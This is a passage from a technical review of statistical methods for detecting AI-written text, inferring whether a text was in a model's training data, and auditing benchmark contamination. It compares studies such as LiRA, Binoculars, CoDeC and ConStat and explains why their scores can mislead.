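Binoculars has done less well on text from some other models and in other tests. When Hans and colleagues collected new answers from two commercial models in March 2024, it missed 3% of Gemini's but 58% of GPT-4's. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) report average AUROCs for Binoculars of 0.73 and 0.72 on two recent benchmarks, EvoBench and RAID, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 for plain log-likelihood. But at a false positive rate of 5% on RAID, Binoculars caught 37% of AI text and log-likelihood only 8%, so which score is better depends on how many false accusations a user will accept.

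The choice of pair can also matter much more than it did for ChatGPT's text. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran several detectors on the benchmark DetectRL with two model families. The figures are averages of AUROC and F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of AI text detected:

| Score | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| Binoculars | 77.8 | 87.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 67.6 | 59.8 |

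IRM and Binoculars did better with the Llama pair, even though it was smaller, but Fast-DetectGPT did better with the Gemma pair. Sharing a developer with the model that wrote the text explains little of this. With the Llama pair, IRM's AUROC was 0.994 on text by Llama-2-70B, compared with an average of 0.972 over four writing models. With the Gemma pair, it was 0.887 on text by PaLM 2, another Google model, compared with an average of 0.866. IRM's AUROC was thus about 0.02 above average when the pair and the writing model shared a developer, but about 0.1 higher with the Llama pair than with the Gemma pair.

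CPD transfers well with a single model. It scores each token twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token:

```
log(p(token) / s(token)) − KL(p‖s)
```

Here p is the prediction from the full context and s the prediction from the previous token. The first term is how much the longer context raised the token's log-probability, and the second is the increase that the surrogate's predictions imply. Because both predictions come from the same surrogate, some of its errors cancel in the difference between the terms. Tang and colleagues confirmed that this difference varied less within the human and AI groups than either term did.

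The cancellation is incomplete. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the average CPD score of human texts from 0.06 to 1.49, while the average for AI texts stayed near 4.6. A threshold chosen with the first model would probably flag more human texts as AI when used with the second.

Some texts may contain too little evidence for any of these surrogates. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and chatbots asked directly whether an AI had written a post. Across 14 configurations from five model families, AUROCs on short posts about disasters ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. The posts' short length is a likely cause. In tests by Tang and colleagues, extending the same documents from 64 to 256 tokens raised the share of AI text that CPD caught from 40% to 80%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

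### What the successful pairs share

The two models in a Binoculars pair must divide text into the same tokens, and Hans and colleagues found that the method works best when the models perform similarly. If the models differ too much, the denominator mostly measures the difference between their predictions. The Vietnamese and Arabic results suggest that both models must also be good at predicting text in the language being tested.

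A close resemblance between the surrogate and the writer seems less important. Using Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2-XL as the surrogate, Han and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for text by GPT-4o but only 0.76 for text by Falcon-7B, although GPT-2-XL is much closer to Falcon in size and age. Hans and colleagues speculate that detectors transfer because modern language models have similar designs and learn from similar web data. Detectors may also transfer because chatbots tend to choose predictable words, which many surrogates can recognise without predicting the writer's exact choices. But this doesn't hold for every chatbot, since the AUROC for text by Claude 4 was only 0.64 using the same surrogate and nearly the same detection score.

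The best kind of surrogate also depends on the score. Binoculars improved almost steadily as Hans and colleagues gave the second model more instruction tuning, but Tang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made the surrogate worse for both Fast-DetectGPT and CPD. To separate a surrogate's closeness to the model that wrote the text from its general ability, researchers could have several equally capable models each write texts, then score every text with every model.

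## Can a membership test tell training data from text that is merely easy?

A *membership test* is used to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data (a *member*) or not (a *non-member*). It relies on how predictable the text is to the model, which is also why detectors of AI text flag famous speeches, so it has to rule out that the text is just easy to predict. Researchers usually call these tests membership inference attacks, because an attacker could use them to find out whose medical records a hospital's model trained on.

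### Why a low loss proves little

Training on a text lowers the model's *loss* on it, which is the average surprise per token, so the simplest test flags any text with a low loss. But loss usually differs between texts by far more than one pass of training changes it. Suppose a model never trained on a particular copy of a standard software licence but has a loss of only 0.5 nats per token on it, because the training data contained hundreds of similar copies. Training once on an unusual poem lowers the model's loss on it from 4.0 to 3.9, so the test flags the licence but misses the poem.

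*Difficulty calibration* tries to correct for this by comparing the loss with that of a reference model:

```
score = loss under reference − loss under target
```

This is the log-ratio score per token. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the ideal reference as an average over models trained on other data from the same distribution as the target's training data. For a single text, the intended reference is the target model trained without that text.

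### How LiRA works

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed on image classifiers, estimates what the loss would be both with and without the text. For each text, the tester takes these steps:

1. Train many reference models with the target's architecture and recipe, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of the models will have trained on the text in question.
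2. Measure the text's loss under every reference model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. Measure the text's loss under the target, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose a news article has an average loss of 2.40 under the references that trained on it and 2.50 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.42, the ratio is 3.3, which is how many times as likely this loss is if the target trained on the article than if it didn't. The software licence would have a loss of about 0.5 in both groups, so its ratio would stay near 1 no matter how low its loss was.

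LiRA is still vulnerable to a mismatch. If the reference models are slightly weaker than the target, their losses on the article might all be 0.1 higher, averaging 2.50 with the article in training and 2.60 without it. A target that never trained on the article and has a loss of 2.50 then gets a ratio of 7.4 to 1 in favour of membership. With matched references, the ratio would have been 7.4 to 1 against.

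A version called *offline* LiRA takes less compute. It uses only models that didn't train on the text and tests whether the target's loss is unusually low compared with theirs. The tester can reuse the same reference models for new texts, but has no estimate of how much training on each text would lower a model's loss on it.

### Using one reference

Most testers can't afford to train dozens of models, so they subtract the loss of one existing model. They then can't tell how much a text's loss normally varies from one training run to another. A gap of 0.08 nats is informative for the news article, whose loss varies by only about 0.05. It would mean little for a text whose loss varied by 0.3, but both texts would get the same score.

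The error from a mismatched reference also goes straight into the score. Suppose the actual reference trained on little legal writing, but did train on the same encyclopedia as the target:

| Text | Loss under target | Loss under intended reference | Correct score | Loss under actual reference | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article (member) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Court notice (non-member) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
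| Encyclopedia entry (member) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0 |

The target never trained on the court notice, but the notice gets the highest score because the actual reference predicts legal language badly. The encyclopedia entry looks unseen because both models trained on it. With a threshold of 0.1, the test would wrongly flag the notice as training data and miss the entry.

### Near-chance results on pretraining data

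Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five cheap methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. That data is the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. They took members from its training portion and non-members from its test portion, so the two groups came from the same sources. As the single reference they used StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, because it worked best of those they tried. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and duplicates removed from its training data, the AUROCs were:

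| Source of texts | Loss alone | Loss minus reference loss | Loss divided by compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 |

The method in the last column replaces the reference model with an ordinary compression program, on the theory that easy text compresses well. It did little better than loss alone. The reference model helped more, but most results were still close to guessing.

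On code, subtracting the reference's loss made the test worse. StableLM may have trained on many of the same files, like the encyclopedia entry above. Another possibility is that the members were easier code. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that closely matched training data, which may have left code that is harder for any model to predict. Subtracting the reference's loss would then have removed an advantage unrelated to membership. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish these explanations.

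Duan and colleagues found that most other reference models did poorly, and that combining all of them did not help. A good reference needs training data from the same distribution as the target's but with few of the same texts. Developers of large models typically collect whatever they can from the web, so their datasets overlap.

The distinction between members and non-members is also blurry, because a model can have trained on much of a text's wording even if the text itself was not in its training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unseen code.

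### Training 128 references

These results left open whether the tests failed because of poor references or because the models retained too little about individual texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running LiRA properly in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of pools of web text. The references shared the target's architecture, training recipe and data pool, so there was almost no mismatch.

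They first varied the number of references for a model with 140 million parameters. The AUROC was 0.594 with 4 references, 0.678 with 64 and 0.683 with 128. Doubling the number to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%, so they used 128 in the rest of their experiments.

With few references, another reference-based test, RMIA, worked better. It compares a text's ratio of target to reference scores with the same ratio for thousands of other texts. RMIA reached 0.643 with 4 references but only 0.658 with 64. Someone who can train only a few models may therefore do better with RMIA, although it needs a large set of comparison texts to work at very low false positive rates.

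Even with 128 well-matched references, LiRA's AUROC was only 0.547 to 0.699 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and it showed no steady trend by size. Better references can't fix this, because a single pass leaves only a faint trace of most texts. Repetition makes the trace stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for ten passes, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

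High scores were not reliable for individual texts either. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be members, 287 were non-members. Half of the texts in the pool were members, which is more favourable to the test than most real investigations. If only one candidate in ten were a member, only 22% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would be members. Many verdicts also depended on chance and could change if the target was retrained with the data in a different order.

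These findings apply most directly to models of up to 1 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues found that vulnerability grew with model size when they held the amount of training data fixed, so a much larger model that trained repeatedly on some texts could be more vulnerable.

### How much the choice of reference matters

Membership tests do much better on fine-tuned models, because developers often fine-tune on small datasets for several passes. The base model from before fine-tuning is also an obvious reference, although the intended reference is a model fine-tuned in the same way on everything except the text in question.

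In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on clinical notes for three passes. Its perplexity fell from 51.9 to 7.7 on the notes it trained on, and from 52.3 to 11.9 on notes it had never seen. The log-ratio between the fine-tuned and base models is therefore about 1.9 nats per token on the training notes and about 1.5 on the unseen notes, so most of the score on a training note reflects the model learning how clinical notes are written. This hardly lowers the AUROC when every candidate is a clinical note. But a tester who chose the threshold using news articles would probably flag most clinical notes, whether or not the model had trained on them.

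Jawad and colleagues' own test looks at the 20 to 30 tokens that the target predicts worst in each text. It counts how often the target gives the correct token a higher probability than the reference does. They ran this test on models fine-tuned for one pass on clinical notes, with three references for each target:

| Target | Reference | AUROC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
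| Qwen3-0.6B | Its own base model | 0.884 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.872 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-2-2B, different tokenizer | 0.525 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | Its own base model | 0.698 | 5.2% |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | 0.667 | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | Qwen3-0.6B, different tokenizer | 0.600 | 0% |

For Qwen3, the related model had almost as high an AUROC as the base model, but it identified far fewer members at a 1% false positive rate. The second measure matters more when a false accusation would be seriously harmful.

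The test collapsed with Gemma, which uses a different tokenizer, because Gemma in effect received gibberish. A tokenizer turns text into numbers, and the same number stands for different pieces of text in different vocabularies. Jawad and colleagues encoded each note with the target's tokenizer and gave the same numbers to both models. The result shows that this test needs a shared tokenizer, but not that Gemma would be a poor reference if it received the real note. A tester could let each model use its own tokenizer and compare their log-likelihoods for the whole text, although this would give up the token-by-token comparison.

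A shared tokenizer does not guarantee a good reference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used a score based on the tokens where the target's top guess is wrong. At those positions, it divides the total rise in log-probability relative to the reference by the total fall. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on news articles and compared 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members:

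| Reference | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Its own base model | 0.895 |
| The base model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.789 |
| The same architecture with random weights | 0.591 |
| The target itself | 0.500 |

The drop with DistilGPT-2 was 0.106 here, compared with 0.03 in Jawad and colleagues' test. One likely reason is size, since DistilGPT-2 has 82 million parameters, ordinary GPT-2 has 124 million and GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion. But the two experiments also used different scores and texts.

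Carlini and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in image classifiers. LiRA worked best when the reference models had the target's architecture, but it did only slightly worse when they had a similar architecture from the same family.

Small differences between references need some caution, because results also vary between training runs. When Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 again with two other random seeds, the AUROC fell from 0.884 to about 0.83, a larger change than they got from swapping the base model for Qwen2.5.

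### Building a reference from the target's own outputs

A fine-tuned model's developer usually keeps the dataset private, so an outsider rarely has texts from the same distribution on which to train a better reference. Fu and colleagues propose generating such texts with the target model. The tester prompts it with short extracts from public texts, then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the continuations and uses this copy as the reference. This reference should pick up the dataset's general style, which the base model lacks, without learning most of the individual texts.

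In Fu and colleagues' baselines, a closer reference improved detection. A single-reference test that used the base model had AUROCs of 0.699, 0.648 and 0.747 on three datasets, averaged over four target models. These rose to 0.744, 0.707 and 0.797 when the reference was fine-tuned on a public dataset from the same domain. In a separate comparison, a reference trained on the target's own outputs did only slightly worse than one trained on texts from the same distribution as the target's training data. Using extracts from unrelated texts as prompts lowered the method's AUROC by at most 3.6%.

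Fu and colleagues' full test reached averages of 0.938, 0.909 and 0.924, which they take as evidence that the target's own outputs make a better reference. But the full test also replaces the log-likelihood with a score that compares the probability of a text with the probabilities of slightly reworded versions. These averages alone therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

Ilić and colleagues got no benefit in their set-up from training a reference on the target's outputs. That reference had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.895 for the plain base model. This result covers one target and one score, so it does not rule out gains elsewhere. The method could also miss the texts that the target has memorised best. If the target's outputs repeat some of its training texts word for word, the reference is trained on those texts and predicts them well too.

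### Nobody can sample the missing model

The researchers in these experiments knew which texts were members, but a newspaper that accuses a developer of training on its article does not. It has to convince a court that its test would rarely flag a text the model was not trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no outsider can show such a low false positive rate for an arbitrary text and a large commercial model.

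Suppose the developer collects its training data, removes the article and trains the model, then repeats the training many times. In their argument, the false positive rate is the share of those runs in which the test still flags the article. To estimate it, the newspaper would need models trained without the article. It has only one model, doesn't know whether that model was trained on the article, and lacks the data, the training procedure and the money to train others.

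A common substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen. But this measures how often the test flags unseen texts for one model, not how often it flags the article across many models that never trained on it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models that never trained on the article have a loss on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training, and their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50% for the article.

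Real losses are unlikely to behave so oddly, but the newspaper can't check this for its own article without retraining. The substitute texts may also differ from the article in date, topic or style.

Even the idea of a model trained without a text can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". If a developer removed every extract of the books from its training data, its model would still assign the published books a higher probability than copies that use the name Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles mention Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a version of the web in which all those pages were about Leo Osborne.

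Someone with enough money and access could solve part of the problem by retraining, but testing even one text takes many runs. Hayes and colleagues had about 64 reference models trained without any given text. If a test flagged the text under none of the 64, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate was below about 4.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. LiRA's users can claim lower rates from fewer models because the method assumes that losses follow a bell curve, including in the tails, where there are few observations to check that assumption. A developer that could retrain its model hundreds of times could settle the question more cheaply by searching its training data.

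### What a membership score can support

Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests where the tester controls the training data. A researcher testing a privacy defence can train models with and without chosen texts and measure the false positive rate directly. The result applies only to those models and texts, so an AUROC of 0.9 on a fine-tuned GPT-2 doesn't give a false positive rate for a commercial chatbot.

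A test can also be useful as a filter before a more reliable check. An investigator might rank 100,000 articles by score and examine the top 100 by other means, so that false positives waste some effort but do not lead to accusations. A high score could also justify asking a developer to search its records. From the score alone, the newspaper can say only that the developer's model predicts the article better than a named reference model does, and by how much.

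Some testers add up weak scores over a whole dataset, which reduces random error but not any error the texts share. Publishers can insert random strings before publication to know the odds of a false match without retraining a model.

For text that is already public, Zhang and colleagues recommend *extraction*, getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If a short prompt has many plausible continuations, a model that never trained on the passage is very unlikely to reproduce it by chance. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming that the continuations are about equally likely. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, the estimated rate is one in a million. The estimate is rough because nobody can count plausible continuations exactly, and a famous passage may have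 reached the model through quotations elsewhere.

Extraction also misses most training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest, 713 were members, and Hayes and colleagues tried to extract each of these. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and tried to get it to reproduce the next 50. None could be extracted with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

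## Do contamination tests find leaked benchmarks or differences between texts?

*Benchmark contamination* means that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, so the model's score may partly reflect memory instead of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) call a dataset fully contaminated if every item in it was in the training data, and partially contaminated if at least one was. The surest check is to search the training data, but no developer of the ten leading models they looked at in October 2024 had disclosed it.

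Auditors therefore test how the model behaves on the benchmark. Membership scores for single texts are often little better than chance, but averaging them over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions can reveal a weak signal. Most auditors compare the benchmark, or *suspect set*, with control texts and treat any difference in the averages as evidence of a leak. However, a mismatch in topic, style or difficulty between the two sets can also produce such a difference.

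*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. A popular test collection pairs older Wikipedia text, which the Pythia models trained on, with text written after their training data was collected. A common membership score separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.7. Maini and colleagues then replaced the older text with Wikipedia text that developers had held out of training. The models had seen neither set, but the AUROC was still 0.7. When they compared training text with held-out text from the same period, the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

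### Controls from the same source

The method that Maini and colleagues propose, also called LLM Dataset Inference, needs controls that the model has never seen and that come from the same distribution as the suspect set. It has four steps:

1. Split the suspect set and the control set in half.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for each text in the first halves, such as its loss and its loss relative to a reference model.
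3. Fit a linear regression that combines these scores to tell suspect texts (labelled 0) from controls (labelled 1).
4. Apply the regression to the second halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score lower on average.

The stated null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set, but the t-test evaluates a different hypothesis, that the suspect texts' average score is at least as high as the controls'. Rejecting the second hypothesis refutes the first only if the two averages would have been equal had the model not trained on the suspect set. The regression makes this assumption less likely to hold, because it is fitted to any differences that separate the sets. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) makes the same objection to classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

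Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure on ten random splits, combine the p-values, and report that the model was trained on the text if the result is below 0.1. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so a low p-value on one split by chance can't trigger a detection, but a real difference in style can because it appears in all ten splits.

With matched controls, the method detected training on all 20 subsets of the Pile in the largest Pythia model, and it raised no false alarms when the model had been trained on neither set. Maini and colleagues suggest that, outside such experiments, an author could use unpublished drafts as controls, although a rejected draft may differ from the published version in ways other than whether the model was trained on it.

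Contamination tests can raise false alarms even when they compare random splits of one person's writing. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them, and ran the test on two sets of the remaining posts. A text classifier could barely tell the two sets apart (AUROC 0.52), but the test reported training with a p-value of 0.002. It raised a false alarm in all five versions of the experiment. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. The p-values may also be too low, because the t-test treats several passages from one post as independent evidence.

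### Synthetic controls

Zhao and colleagues' solution, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates the controls. They fine-tune a language model on part of the suspect texts, cut the rest into snippets of at most 64 tokens, and have the model write a new ending for each snippet. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings serve as the controls.

Generated text still differs from human text, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell human endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses membership scores from the model under audit. The null hypothesis is that the second classifier separates the endings no better than the first. The membership scores can have only positive weights, because generated endings tend to be simpler than human ones and a negative weight could turn that difference into false evidence of training.

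Their experiments show that the test fails if either safeguard is missing. When they used GPT-4 paraphrases as controls, the text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99. The membership scores could add almost nothing to that, so the test missed real training. Without the text-only baseline, the test reported training even on text the model was not trained on.

The complete method detected training on all 16 Pile subsets tested and raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.05. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so a threshold of 0.1 would have flagged them.

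Zhao and colleagues argue that any advantage of the second classifier must come from the model's training. This holds only if the first classifier already captures every useful difference between real and generated text. A model's loss can help identify AI-written text even if the model was not trained on that text, which is how surrogate detectors work. Membership scores can therefore improve the second classifier without any leak.

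### The model as its own reference

CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, needs no control texts. It scores each item in a dataset twice, once alone and once after another item from the same dataset:

```
Δ = log-likelihood with the example − log-likelihood without it
CoDeC score = share of items with Δ < 0
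```

The reference is the model's own score without the added example. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt memorised sequences. Zawalski and colleagues treat contamination scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous.

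Using the same model twice cancels much of each item's difficulty, but not differences in how helpful the example is. A random example from a very diverse dataset may be useless, and such datasets scored up to 60% even when the model hadn't seen them. A model's training can also interfere with the test. The open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and switch to chat-style dialogue.

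CoDeC separated datasets in a model's training data from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999. But the unseen datasets were mostly newer and from other sources, such as recent benchmarks, books and a Slack log, so this comparison can't show whether CoDeC distinguishes training questions from similar unseen ones. In another experiment, fine-tuning a model on questions from the benchmark MMLU also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove membership in the training data, and present CoDeC as a measure of how much a model relies on a dataset's patterns.

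### Other models and a second benchmark

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines a model as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar benchmark predicts, regardless of what it was trained on. The test therefore needs a comparable second benchmark and a set of uncontaminated reference models.

The reference models correct for differences in difficulty. ConStat finds where the target ranks among them on the second benchmark, then looks up the score at that rank on the original one. In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. The null hypothesis is

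```
actual score − predicted score ≤ δ
```

where δ is the inflation the auditor will tolerate, usually zero. ConStat calculates the p-value by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the reference models.

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them, producing 61 usable models. With newly generated questions as the second benchmark, ConStat detected 98.4% of these models, and its estimates of score inflation closely tracked the true values.

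They offer several protections against poor reference models:

- They test each reference model against the others. This revealed an estimated inflation of 8 points for Mistral-7B on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and they removed that model from the set.
- Resampling the reference models makes the p-value reflect uncertainty about which models they happened to choose.
- They add an imaginary model that guesses at random. It can't be contaminated, and it anchors the prediction at low scores when there are few real reference models.

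They also argue that any contaminated reference models left in the set make the test more conservative, because inflated scores on the original benchmark raise the score predicted for the target. This protects against false alarms but can hide real contamination. The argument also doesn't cover leaks of the second benchmark. Suppose the reference models would score 50% on both benchmarks without leaks, but a leak raises their second score to 60%. An uncontaminated target that scores 60% on both would then have an original score that appears inflated by 10 points.

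The choice of second benchmark can cause larger errors. ConStat estimated that Microsoft's Phi-2 had a GSM8K score inflated by 39 points when the comparison was MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that a difference in format explains the estimate. Models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K, but the MathQA test required them to answer with a single token naming an option. The reference models correct for difficulty that affects all models alike, but not for a format that hurts the target model more than the others.

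### An audit of 25 models

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC on 25 models. They did not test ConStat. In the cases with known answers, 201 of 335 outcomes were correct, or 60%:

| Task | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile subsets | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
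| Benchmark splits, OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |
| Always answering "not trained on" | 96 of 144 | 28 of 47 | 96 of 144 |

The last row follows from the labels in the paper's tables. In most cases the model had not trained on the data, so a rule that always gave that answer would have been right 220 times. Only LLM Dataset Inference did better. It found 23 of 48 cases of training and raised 14 false alarms in the other 96. CoDeC's total is low partly because Zarzecki and colleagues counted its ambiguous scores as errors.

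**Pile subsets.** In the first task, auditors had only 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets, about as much text as a benchmark contains. LLM Dataset Inference made no mistakes on three subsets but missed training on Common Crawl web pages in all four Pythia models. This may be partly because the four scores that Zarzecki and colleagues list include none based on altered versions of a text, which Maini and colleagues had found important for this subset. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference missed all 16 cases of training and raised four false alarms. CoDeC flagged everything, including held-out text. On Common Crawl, for example, it gave training text scores of 86% to 88% and held-out text 84% to 86%.

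The second task used OLMo 2, a family of open models trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on its test questions. According to Zarzecki and colleagues, the models had not trained on either split of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, whether or not the models had trained on them. The MMLU and DROP flags are errors only if the paper's labels are right, since copies of those questions could appear elsewhere in the training data.

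Post-Hoc Dataset Inference detected training on GSM8K only in the largest model. It was correct in 13 of 15 cases, but 12 of the 15 involved unseen data, so a test that never detected training would have been correct in 12. CoDeC's scores fell as the models grew, and were sometimes lower for training data than for unseen data. It gave the 13-billion-parameter model a score of 17% on the GSM8K questions the model had trained on, but between 60% and 80% on the test questions.

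LLM Dataset Inference raised no false alarms on the seven medical models, but it detected only 4 of 14 cases of training. It missed training on the exam benchmark MedQA-USMLE in every model. Two of those models, both versions of Google's MedGemma, scored 0% on the same training questions under CoDeC.

The PLLuM family of Polish models includes base models and versions with further training. LLM Dataset Inference missed 11 of 12 cases of training on instruction data, for which the evaluation sets contained only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples. On preference data, it flagged the training split for all 11 models, although the paper's totals imply that only three had trained on it. The false alarms included all five base models, which had not yet had any such training, so the difference between the splits must have been enough to trigger the test.

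Nobody outside the companies knows which benchmarks Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 trained on. Most of these families had high CoDeC scores, and LLM Dataset Inference often flagged benchmark training splits. Gemma 3 had lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that it probably did not train on GSM8K's training questions. This comparison is more informative than a flag on one model because all three families were tested on the same texts. The evidence is still indirect because models can react differently to the same difference in style.

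### Why a benchmark's own test split can be a bad control

Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test splits can differ in difficulty, style or construction, even though the test split seems a natural control. For example, the creators might check test questions more carefully and discard the ambiguous ones. The remaining questions would then be easier or harder to predict than the training questions, and LLM Dataset Inference could learn the difference. This would plausibly explain the false alarms on MMLU and DROP, but Zarzecki and colleagues do not measure how well a text-only classifier separates those splits.

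Braun sets a stricter standard for controls, under which someone who saw only the texts should do no better than chance at guessing which set each came from if the benchmark had not leaked. A random split made before training meets this standard exactly. A commissioned set of matched questions can come close. GSM1k's creators, for example, matched it to GSM8K on the share of people who solve the questions, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Held-out text from the same corpus can also work, but only if the corpus did not change over time. Most existing benchmarks have no such controls, and Braun advises creators to reserve a matched set when they release a new benchmark.

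### How synthetic text hid the evidence of training

Zarzecki and colleagues traced the failures of Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on the Pile to its generator. With only 2,000 documents per subset, the generator wrote unconvincing endings, and the text-only classifier separated them from real ones with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Adding membership scores helped a little, but the improvement did not depend on training in the expected way. These are the results for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters:

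| Real text | Text only | With membership scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, trained on | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.021 |
| Common Crawl, unseen | 0.882 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| Hacker News, trained on | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.013 |
| Hacker News, unseen | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.030 |

On Common Crawl, the gain was almost the same with and without training. On Hacker News, it was more than twice as large for unseen text, and this subset produced all four false alarms. The membership scores were probably helping the classifier recognise generated text.

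To check whether the generator was responsible, Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with endings released by Zhao and colleagues, which came from a generator trained on nearly all of each subset. The text-only AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The false alarms disappeared, and all nine remaining errors were failures to detect training, mostly on Common Crawl and Stack Exchange.

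### False alarms and missed leaks need different remedies

Suppose a benchmark's questions have an average loss 0.05 nats per token below that of the controls, and losses in both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5. A one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.24 with 100 texts in each set and about 0.013 with 1,000. These p-values are the same whether the gap comes from training or from simpler wording. If it comes from training, adding texts would reveal a leak that the smaller test misses, but if it comes from wording, the larger test raises a false alarm and adding texts would only make the auditor more confident in it.

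An auditor whose contamination test raises a false alarm needs better controls. If the test finds nothing, the auditor needs to know whether it could have detected a leak large enough to matter. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that "no evidence" can mean either a clean benchmark or a weak test.

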